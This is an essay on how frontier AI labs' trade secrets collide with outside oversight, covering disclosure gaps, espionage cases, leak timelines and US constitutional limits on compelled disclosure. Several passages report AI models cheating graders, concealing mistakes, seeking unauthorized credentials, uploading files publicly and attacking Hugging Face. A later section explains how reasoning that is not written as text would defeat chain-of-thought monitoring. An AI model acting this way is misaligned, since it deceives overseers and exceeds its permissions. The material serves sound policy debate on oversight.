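# Trade secrets and outside oversight at frontier AI labs

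## What frontier labs keep secret and who asks to see it

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish test scores and product descriptions but withhold most of what a competitor would need to build the same models. The dispute over trade secrets and oversight is about the part of this material that outsiders would also need to judge whether a model is dangerous, or whether a company's account of its own safety work is true.

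A trade secret is, roughly, information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. To get a patent, by contrast, an inventor must publish a description detailed enough for others to follow. In return, the inventor gets a right to exclude others from using the invention, which generally lasts 20 years according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. A trade secret needs no registration and has no fixed term, but according to *Trade Secret Policy*, an archived page of the US Patent and Trademark Office, the protection covers only unauthorized disclosure and use. It ends if the owner fails to maintain secrecy. A rival who arrives at the same method through its own research, or by taking a product apart, is free to use it and, according to WIPO's *Trade Secrets*, can even patent it. A lab that relies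 on secrecy therefore has a legal reason to be careful about what it discloses to anyone, including people who mean it no harm.

### The inventory

The architecture is the design of the neural network, including how many layers and parameters (adjustable numbers) it has and how its parts connect. The training data is the text, code and images from which the network learns, and the mixture is the share that comes from each source. Labs find good mixtures by experiment. DeepMind researchers described one such search in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). They fixed Wikipedia at 2% and code at 3%, tried seven weightings of the other sources, and compared the results on four sets of text. The best mixture gave 50% of the remaining weight to the lab's own web collection, 30% to books, and 10% each to news and a second web collection. A competitor can learn this mixture from the paper without running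 the trials.

Outsiders want the same list for other reasons. In *How the EU AI Act Can Increase Transparency Around AI Training Data*, Warso and Gahntz (2024) point to publishers, email users and researchers, who want to know, respectively, whether a company crawled their sites, whether it trained on their messages, and what it filtered out. An industry association had argued that trade secrets in this area need protection "at all costs". Warso and Gahntz answer that the EU AI Act requires only a summary of the data, not the data itself.

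Outsiders can also partly infer the data mixture. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, the programs that cut text into the units a model reads. The usual way to build a tokenizer is to merge the most frequent character pairs first, so the order of the merges reflects how common those pairs were in the text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses that order to estimate that code made up 62.6% of the text used to build GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that the non-English share rose from 3.2% for GPT-3.5 to 39.0% for GPT-4o. The data used to train the models themselves may differ. According to WIPO, the law does not let the owner of a trade secret stop a rival who works it out this way.

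Later in training, labs use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks in a simulated setting, called an environment, and a grader (a program or a second model) scores each attempt. A badly built grader rewards cheating. Gray Swan, a safety start-up, has tested models for this behavior from outside the labs. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tests caught OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploiting loopholes in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Explaining such a large gap would probably require examining the environments and graders, which the companies keep private.

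The way a lab divides its compute, or processor time, among teams reveals where it expects progress and how much it devotes to safety. Anthropic said in September 2026 that 6% to 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task, go to safety monitoring, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. The same disclosure covered researcher workflows and internal agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step work inside the company. Anthropic said it had roughly 30,000 agents at work at any given time and that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning Claude takes a task from a broad instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves.

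The tools and methods behind figures like these are more valuable to a rival than the figures themselves. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) explains that a lab might never sell a system that speeds up AI research, because it would speed up a competitor's research too. But problems can also start unseen in systems that stay inside a lab. In the week of Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI described six earlier incidents, previously unknown outside the company, in which its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, sought credentials without authorization and uploaded files to the public internet.

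An evaluation suite is the set of tests a lab runs on its models. Labs publish the scores far more readily than the tests, partly because a score is worthless if the model has trained on the questions. But they also omit details that this reason doesn't explain. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, reviewed seven models from 2024 and, in *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, criticized companies for routinely leaving out how they formatted the questions and which settings they used.

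The last item is the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Starting with its o1 model in 2024, OpenAI showed users a summary instead.

| What the lab withholds | What a rival would gain | What an overseer would learn about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Design choices it would otherwise test at its own expense | The model's size, and which earlier models could have passed on their flaws |
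| Training data and mixture | A proven recipe, and leads on sources worth licensing | Whether the data contain personal, copyrighted or hazardous material, and what the lab filtered out |
| Reinforcement-learning environments and graders | Ready-made tasks with scoring | Which behavior the training rewards, and whether cheating pays |
| Compute allocation | The lab's bets on future research | How much goes to safety work, and how much to speeding up AI research |
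| Researcher workflows and internal agents | Tools and methods that accelerate its own research | How fast AI is speeding up AI development, what the agents can reach, how closely people supervise them |
| Evaluation suites | The targets the lab steers by, and questions to train on | Whether the tests could catch a dangerous ability, and whether the published scores hold up |
| Raw chain of thought | Worked reasoning on which to train a competing model | Signs of deception that the final answer leaves out, provided the text reflects the model's actual reasoning |

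### Four grounds for withholding

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, gave three reasons for hiding the model's chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring. Only competitive advantage concerns trade secrets. The monitoring reason was that OpenAI wanted to check the reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating a user. For that to work, it could not train the model to keep its reasoning presentable, and it did not want users to see the reasoning without such training.

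Labs can withhold information on four grounds. The first is commercial value, the basis of trade secrecy in the strict sense. The second is security against theft, since a detailed map of a lab's defenses would help a thief whether or not it would help a competitor. Delaney and Acharya recall that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. The third is the danger of misuse. A test that records the correct steps for making a pathogen could have no commercial value and still be too dangerous to publish. The fourth is privacy or legal privilege, which covers users' conversations, staff records and lawyers' advice.

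It matters which reason a lab gives for secrecy, because each justifies withholding different amounts of information from different people. For example, a government biologist may read the pathogen test even though the public may not. Security is a better reason for withholding the details of a safeguard than for hiding that it exists. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of what AI companies publish, found that 8 of 13 companies describe their measures against theft of model weights (the learned parameters that in effect make up the model). The eight include Anthropic and Google, though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure at that level of detail reduces security little, if at all.

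Fear of lawsuits is a fifth motive, separate from the four grounds. Wan and colleagues think that copyright litigation discourages companies from describing their data and that liability discourages them from reporting risks. ARI suspects much the same. Attorney-client privilege protects what a company tells its lawyers, but it doesn't make an embarrassing fact about a dataset confidential.

### Who asks, and what counts as an answer

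Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask what information companies should publish, for whom, and to inform which decisions. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.) There are four main audiences. Anything the public can read, rivals can read too. Outside evaluators see more, under contracts that restrict what they repeat. Regulators receive what a statute lets them demand or what a company volunteers. Courts can order a party to a lawsuit to produce documents and can limit who reads them. A lab can safely show more to a narrower audience, but everyone else then has to rely more on the word of the few who looked.

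Transparency means making information public, while verification means confirming that a claim is true, whether or not the underlying information becomes public. Anthropic's 26% figure is transparent, but the announcement alone does not verify it, because the company chose the definition and published the result. An evaluator could also inspect a lab's records and publish only a confirmation that a figure is correct. Anthropic has announced that it will let outside evaluators see roughly as much of its internal systems as its own risk staff can, according to Scripps News. This would be a step toward verification and would not require Anthropic to make anything else public. Most public data on model safety still comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica.

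### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Labs used to publish much more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI's researchers introduced GPT-3, gave the model's size (175 billion parameters in 96 layers), its learning rate and its data mixture. The rounded shares were 60% filtered web crawl, 22% from a second web collection, 8% from each of two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. The paper also reported how many times the model passed over each source, from 0.43 for one of the book collections to 3.4 for Wikipedia. It disclosed that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining would cost too much, so readers knew to treat some scores with suspicion. But it described the book collections only as "internet-based", so a writer could not tell from it whether her own book had been used.

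OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the standard design for language models), trained on public and licensed data and then refined using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not say which reason applied to which item. Withholding the training method could conceivably help prevent misuse, but it is hard to see how withholding the list of hardware would, so commercial value seems the likelier explanation for that omission.

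In the report, OpenAI did disclose some information an overseer might want. It checked its benchmarks for overlap with the training data and threw out one test suite after finding parts of it there. It also committed to independent auditing and planned to show further technical details to third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI had therefore already promised in 2023 to tell a few outsiders what it kept from the public, but it set no date and named no recipients.

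### Disclosure now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the most systematic picture of what companies publish. For the latest edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The team compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, from public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then saw their draft scores and could contest them or disclose more. This raised the average by almost ten points, so the final scores partly reflect how much effort each company put into the process.

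The mean came to 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, all three of them firms that sell mainly to businesses. Among the frontier labs Anthropic had 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. The breakdown by topic says more about secrecy than the totals do:

| Share of indicators satisfied | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Mean of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25% | 33% | 8% | 0% | 31% |
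| Properties of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Compute | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| Basic information about the model | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 32% |
| Safeguards offered to users and customers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 75% |

The labs publish the information customers need but very little about what went into their models. They are partly open about evaluations. Twelve of the 13 companies publish capability results, but only two publish the code and prompts needed to reproduce them, and none adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests. The GPT-3 paper disclosed more about this overlap in 2020.

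IBM satisfied every indicator on data, compute and methods, which shows that a company can gather and publish this information if it wants to. Because IBM also stayed in business, Wan and colleagues read the spread of scores as evidence that secrecy is largely a choice. That inference is weaker than it looks, since frontier labs probably have more to lose. IBM said the model it described cost about $10 million, while Delaney and Acharya put frontier training runs at close to $1 billion, and a frontier recipe is presumably worth more to whoever copies it.

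The mean score had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The drop in 2025 made headlines, but the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine carried over unchanged, and the team deliberately made several stricter. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

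In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported this edition as the current one. The edition scored models that have long since had successors, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and it predates the incident reports and the figures on internal agents that the two companies released in September 2026.

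## What secrecy protects, and for how long

A lab may run hundreds of experiments to find a better training method that it can then describe in one sentence. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discussed these "algorithmic secrets" in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Her term covers model designs, training recipes, practical know-how and research ideas, which she said often amount to a few sentences that a thief could take from an internal message. The economic case for secrecy depends on methods costing much more to find than to copy. If every competitor could read about a method as soon as the lab found it, the lab would have paid for research that helped its rivals as much as itself, and its investors would be less willing to fund more.

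John Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering at UCLA, told a House subcommittee in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (2025) that even companies that call their models "open" almost always keep something back, because giving away everything would undercut their business. Christopher Mohr, the president of a software trade association, said at the same hearing that the most valuable part of a technology may be how it works (House Judiciary Committee, *Protecting Our Edge*, transcript, 2025).

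But a lab doesn't earn its returns from secrecy alone. A rival who learns the recipe still needs chips, data and skilled people to use it, and Toner counts access to the best chips as a major advantage of the US labs. Secrecy also makes every lab pay to discover the same things. So the economic argument is a good one for protecting a specific method until rivals find it for themselves. It gives a lab little reason to hide, say, how often its model cheats. (A bad figure might cost the lab customers, but that is exactly why customers would want to see it.)

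### Theft and the Ding case

Villasenor's sharper argument is about espionage. An executive order of October 2023, since revoked, would have required some AI companies to tell the government how they protected their model weights, where their large computing clusters were, and how powerful those clusters were. Villasenor argued that hackers working for foreign states would have targeted a database of this information and probably breached it. He cited an earlier breach of US government computers that exposed the records of 21.5 million people. The subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, also distrusted the courts to keep secrets, saying that a protective order "is just a promise".

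This argument is convincing for the information Villasenor chose, which essentially describes a lab's security measures. It is much less convincing for test results or incident reports, which would be of little help to a thief. Villasenor would also let the government collect trade secrets where regulation makes it necessary, provided that it promises confidentiality and asks for as little as possible.

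The prosecution of Linwei Ding shows how AI secrets have left a company. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account, and while still at Google he discussed a job with one Chinese start-up and founded another. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) says he took about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets.

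In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

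But the judge upheld the theft convictions, and by the sentencing on September 1 his tone had changed. He spoke of a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*) and gave Ding a year less a day in prison, above the guideline range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and meanwhile the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

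Ding took the documents using his own Google login, not through disclosures required by a transparency law. His lawyers argued that many employees and contractors could open many of the documents. The jury was not persuaded, but giving many people access is still a weakness, and suppliers add to their number. According to Toner, hackers took four terabytes of data in April 2026 from Mercor, a company that provides training data to leading US labs. Outside evaluators would add still more people, so a lab that admits them has a fair reason to control what they can copy, but refusing to publish what they find is a separate matter.

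### The safety argument

Some people defend secrecy on safety grounds. A lab that publishes a way to make models more capable helps every developer, including those with weaker safeguards. At a House hearing, one speaker described an extreme case in which a foreign adversary copies an American model, strips out the safeguards that stop it from helping with biological weapons, and releases it to the world (Tech Policy Press, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The speaker was talking about copied models, but similar reasoning applies to published methods, because anyone who reads about a method can use it to build a more capable model without safeguards.

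A lead also gives a careful lab time. A lab whose nearest rival is six months behind can spend two of those months on testing and still be first. There is some evidence that labs do slow down. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates frontier models, noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

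A lead helps only if the leading lab uses it to work on safety, and outsiders can't tell whether it does without seeing some of what the lab keeps secret. Secrecy also slows the spread of safety techniques, and it may not produce a lead large enough to matter.

### How long a method stays secret

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, and hid its raw chain of thought. Four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, which anyone could download. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, but one that did not fully catch up. By comparison, open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

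Hiding the reasoning evidently didn't delay OpenAI's competitors for long. This may be because OpenAI had already revealed the most useful fact, that reinforcement learning could train a model to reason. A research director choosing among dozens of uncertain projects might value that fact more than the details.

More systematic estimates also give a few months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate of its was three months. For cyber capabilities alone, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

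The scores behind these averages are very uncertain. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But Kimi's uncertainty range runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the model could be weaker than GPT-5, which was then eight months old, or almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later.

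The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. It also warns that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models look worse than they are. A model can also match a competitor's score without winning its customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

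Even a perfect measurement of the capability gap would be only indirect evidence of how fast methods leak. A rival might learn a method within a week but then need half a year to get the chips to use it, so the gap would last much longer than the secret. Or it might catch up using a different method and never learn the original one. Release dates add another distortion, since a lab may use a method internally for months before it sells a model built with it. The lag in capability can therefore be longer or shorter than the time a method stays secret.

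A frontier lab's closest competitors are other frontier labs, so the gap between open and closed models may also be the wrong one to look at. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out within two months of each other in early 2026, and all scored between 156.1 and 156.7 on Epoch AI's index. Either the important methods had spread among the three companies or each had found its own. Either way, keeping a method secret would have given a company little lead in overall capability, although the method might still have made its models cheaper to train or run.

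Researchers who change jobs often carry algorithmic secrets between companies, according to Toner. The law only partly prevents this. Villasenor explains that engineers may not take an employer's algorithms with them, but may use their general knowledge, skill and experience to write new ones elsewhere. He wants to keep that freedom because much of the American industry consists of companies founded by such engineers. But when a secret is only one sentence long, it must be very hard to distinguish from general knowledge.

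Secrets about hardware and infrastructure probably last longer, because a cluster of ten thousand chips takes more time to copy than a training trick. In November 2023, at least six months after he finished copying Google's files, Ding circulated a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The document was a sales pitch, so it is only weak evidence that the files were still valuable.

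### Distillation and hidden reasoning

A rival can also learn from a model without learning how its owner built it. In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a stronger model and trains a weaker one on them. Labs routinely do this with their own models, and Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. But in early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Anthropic gave the most detail. According to Toner, it named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and counted more than 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts.

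These figures come from the accusers themselves, and they measure how much distillation was attempted, not how much it helped. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but she doubts that distillation is the main reason they keep up. It can replace some stages of training, mainly producing training data, but it cannot reproduce a whole model. The three US companies treated distillation as a breach of their terms of service. It is less clear whether it is also trade secret theft.

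Labs' best commercial reason to withhold the raw chain of thought is that competitors could train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. A transcript of the reasoning is much better training material than an answer alone because it includes every intermediate step. But this is a reason to restrict bulk access, since a competitor needs a great many transcripts. An evaluator investigating one incident may need a few hundred and can read them on the lab's premises.

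The threat of distillation is also a poor reason to keep safety reports short, because the copying happens through the product the lab sells and would continue even if the lab published nothing.

### What a delay would cost

If secrets last only months, a lab could publish its methods after a delay instead of never. To see what this would cost, suppose a lab finds a new training method and earns an extra $100 million for every month in which no rival has it. Without publication, rivals would have an equivalent in use after six months. If the lab publishes, they could use the method two months later. The lab's lead would therefore last for the delay plus two months, up to a maximum of six months.

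| Policy | Extra profit if rivals would need 6 months alone | Extra profit if they would need 12 months | When the public learns the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | $200 million | $200 million | Immediately |
| Publish after 4 months | $600 million | $600 million | After 4 months |
| Never publish | $600 million | $1.2 billion | Only if it leaks |

If the research cost $300 million, publishing it immediately leaves the lab with a $100 million loss, and it would have done better not to start. This is the basic economic case for secrecy. Publishing after four months costs the lab nothing compared with never publishing if the secret would have lasted only six months anyway, but it costs $600 million if the secret would have lasted twelve. A lab that thinks its secrets are unusually durable will therefore resist publishing after any fixed delay, and the estimates of capability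 gaps are too indirect to prove it wrong.

Delay does less for safety. The example assumes that all rivals are alike, but publishing after four months could still help a small or careless developer who would not have found the method in six months, or ever. Four months is also a long time for an overseer to wait. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 between December 2025 and early March 2026, so a report on GPT-5.2 that came out four months late would have described a model two releases old.

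A lab can avoid much of this problem by disclosing what a model can do separately from how the lab made it. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued in 2025 that the public should learn of new capabilities closer to when a company notices them, so that people have time to prepare. A lab could announce at once that its model can help design a pathogen, and publish the training method months later or not at all.

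### Why private evidence holds back safety standards

Cotra's essay, published in September 2026, is about evidence of the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She thinks durably reducing this risk will take industry-wide technical standards. In her view, nobody can write them yet because there is no common understanding of how large the risk is now, what each company does about it, or how well those measures work. Most companies' claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She therefore thinks gathering more evidence is more urgent for now than checking the claims companies already make.

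She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly because competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Sharing details privately is socially and legally awkward. Researchers at the labs tell her that they read other companies' reports for practical help with training and monitoring, but the reports rarely include enough detail to be as useful as they could be. Publication would also bring in scientists who stand to gain much less than lab employees from moving fast. And it would let everyone judge the evaluators, since readers can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one if the evaluator announces only that a lab's risk is acceptable.

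Cotra has a stake in this, because her organization, METR, carries out such investigations. But she also says METR fell short when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by publishing its methodology but not its prompts or code. She accepts that investigators will have to redact some intellectual property.

Cotra wants companies to describe their safety measures precisely enough for a competitor to reproduce them, but that is the detail labs have most reason to protect. A precise account of how a lab trains a model to behave well may also reveal the environments, graders and data that make the model capable. The first lab to publish would give this information to competitors that had not disclosed theirs. That is a reason to require the same disclosure from every lab. It does not justify keeping the evidence private, because, as Cotra notes,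 voluntary private sharing among labs has already proved very difficult.

Villasenor would object to an earlier step in the argument. He told the House subcommittee in May 2025 that he did not believe AI was an existential threat, and his written testimony is most critical of rules that force disclosure before there is any sign that a system is flawed. The incidents that the labs have reported since then look like such signs, which weakens his objection on its own terms. It still has force against demands for the complete inner workings of every model.

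### When one fact is both secret and evidence

Toner thinks secrecy and oversight conflict less than either side assumes. She lists what governments and the public most need: test results, the goals that developers train their models to pursue, a company's reasons for considering its precautions sufficient, data on the use of AI inside the lab, and reports from whistleblowers. Very little of this overlaps with the weights, methods, datasets and chip designs that a thief would want. She is probably right about most of the list, but overseers may need to know a model's architecture, which a thief may also want.

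A standard language model generates text one token, or small piece of text, at a time, based on all the text so far. For each token, information passes once through a fixed stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results into the text. A chain of thought can therefore reveal something about how a model reached its answer, though it may be incomplete or misleading.

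An engineer could change the design so that the model passes its internal state, a long list of numbers, straight to the next step without choosing a token. The state can hold far more information than a token. GPT-3 picked each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a token could carry at most 16 bits. Its internal state at each position was a list of 12,288 numbers, or nearly 200,000 bits at 16 bits per number. A model that reasoned this way might be better or cheaper, but nobody could read its reasoning as text.

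Suppose a lab has built a working model that no longer reasons in text. If the lab disclosed this, competitors would learn which line of research to pursue, much as they did from the announcement of o1. An overseer would learn that monitoring the chain of thought, one of the main ways to catch a model planning something it shouldn't, no longer works. The lab could not redact the disclosure to hide the research direction and still inform the overseer about the loss of monitoring.

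A lab whose model still reasons in text has almost nothing to lose by confirming it, since that is the standard design. If every such lab did so, people would infer that the silent labs' models did not reason in text. A lab that had abandoned readable reasoning might prefer to tell only a regulator or an evaluator bound by contract. That could keep the details from its rivals, but the public would not know that the lab had lost an important means of supervising its model.

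## Trade secret law and the limits on compelled disclosure

Trade secret law mostly governs what other people may do with a company's information. Whether a government can make a lab reveal that information is a separate question, which in the United States depends largely on the Constitution.

### What counts as a trade secret

The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). It covers almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also derive actual or potential economic value from being neither generally known to people who could profit from it nor easy for them to work out by proper means.

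The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has nearly the same test: secrecy, commercial value that comes from the secrecy, and reasonable steps to preserve it. Information is secret if people who normally deal with such material do not generally know it "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a combination can be secret even if every part of it is public. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) reproduces the same wording from TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

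A lab's training-data mixture is probably a trade secret if the lab restricts access to the figures and binds its staff to confidentiality. Labs are widely known to train on Wikipedia and code, but a rival that wanted the best percentages would have to pay for its own trials. A trade secret claim would fail if outsiders could readily recover the figures, for example from a published tokenizer, but so far that method gives only estimates for broad categories. The mixture also stops being a trade secret once it is worth nothing to competitors, even if the lab still hides it, and that may already be true of the mixture behind a 2022 model.

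A reinforcement-learning recipe has a stronger claim to trade secret protection. It includes the tasks, the graders' code, the settings and the order of the training stages, and a rival would struggle to reconstruct all of these from the finished model. But the protection covers only the particular recipe, since it has been common knowledge since 2024 that labs use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

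A general statement of data sources, such as "public web pages, licensed archives, user conversations and synthetic data", will usually not qualify as a trade secret because competitors already know it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that companies can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" than for general information. For instance, a lab could say that it filters its data without revealing a new filtering method. A secrecy claim gets stronger as the statement gets more specific. The name of an obscure archive that no other lab had thought of using could be valuable to a rival.

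### What the law forbids

Both laws forbid misappropriation, which means acquiring a secret by improper means such as theft or bribery, or using or disclosing it in breach of a duty. Ding misappropriated Google's files. A lab does not misappropriate anything when it publishes its own data sources to comply with a statute, and neither does the state that requires it to.

Trade secret law does not by itself exempt an owner from a disclosure statute. The DTSA expressly does not restrict otherwise lawful activity by federal and state governments, and the EU Directive preserves rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest. A lab that wants to withhold information needs either an exemption in the disclosure statute, such as the redaction clauses in state AI safety laws, or a constitutional argument.

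### Takings

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets that state law recognizes as property. Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling them, and to do so it had to submit health and safety data. Congress had changed the rules on what the agency could do with those data.

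The Court divided Monsanto's submissions by date:

- From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute promised to keep data confidential if the company marked them as trade secrets. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that promise, so publishing these data would be a taking and the government would have to pay.
- After September 1978, the statute openly allowed the agency to publish health and safety data. Monsanto knew this when it applied, and it received a valuable registration in return. Publication would not be a taking.
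- Before October 1972, the statute promised nothing either way. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, so publication would not be a taking here either.

The result therefore depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto handed over the data. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, companies should not assume that an agency will keep their information confidential without an explicit assurance or a statute that protects it.

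*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) reached the opposite result. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand, in order of quantity, and let the state publish the lists if this could reduce risks to health. The companies knew these terms, as Monsanto had after 1978, but the federal appeals court for the region still held the requirement unconstitutional. According to the lead opinion, the companies had long relied on the law's protection for their recipes, publication would destroy much of the recipes' value, and the companies got only permission to keep selling a legal product in return. The opinion also found that the state had not shown that publishing full lists would do enough for public health.

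Courts usually decide such cases by weighing three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): the economic harm to the owner, the character and purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner had reasonable expectations when it invested. A company can also claim a "per se" taking, meaning that the government has in effect seized the property outright. Hattingh knows of no case in which that argument has succeeded for a trade secret.

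The most relevant recent ruling is *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, including California. PhRMA, the drug industry's association, had challenged an Oregon law that made manufacturers report on their prices and let the state publish trade secrets from the reports when the public interest required it. PhRMA argued that any such publication would be a taking. The court held that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported that argument, partly because drug companies operate in a highly regulated industry. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on another issue, agreed with the takings holding because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception.

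Inverse Condemnation, a property law blog, objects that nearly every industry is regulated, so governments could use this reasoning to escape almost any claim. PhRMA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take up the same point.

AI is a harder case because almost nobody regulated it when the current labs started. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it had no reason to expect disclosure rules when it developed its data methods. Hattingh replies that no long tradition protects summaries of AI training data, and that California already requires disclosures about products as varied as cookware and pesticides. He thinks it was unreasonable to assume that a new industry would stay unregulated. *Monsanto* partly supports him, since the Court did not infer a promise from the government's silence before 1972. But Monsanto had chosen to give its data to an agency, which a lab that kept its methods secret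 had not done.

How much disclosure a law requires will probably matter more than when it was passed. A requirement to publish the exact data mixture of every model would closely resemble the Massachusetts law on cigarettes, unlike a requirement to list broad categories.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Courts apply one of three tests to a disclosure law:

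| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Generally, when a law dictates the content of speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest, and no adequate way to serve it that restricts speech less |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Ordinarily, when the speech is commercial | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
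| *Zauderer* review (1985) | When a commercial disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial | The requirement reasonably serves a legitimate interest and is not unduly burdensome |

Whether a state can compel a disclosure depends largely on whether the disclosure counts as commercial speech. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Narrows California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit distinguished between two California climate laws on this basis in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on November 9, 2026. The court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated these reports as commercial speech because they contain standardized facts that investors, lenders and insurers use, and it found that the requirement probably passed intermediate scrutiny.

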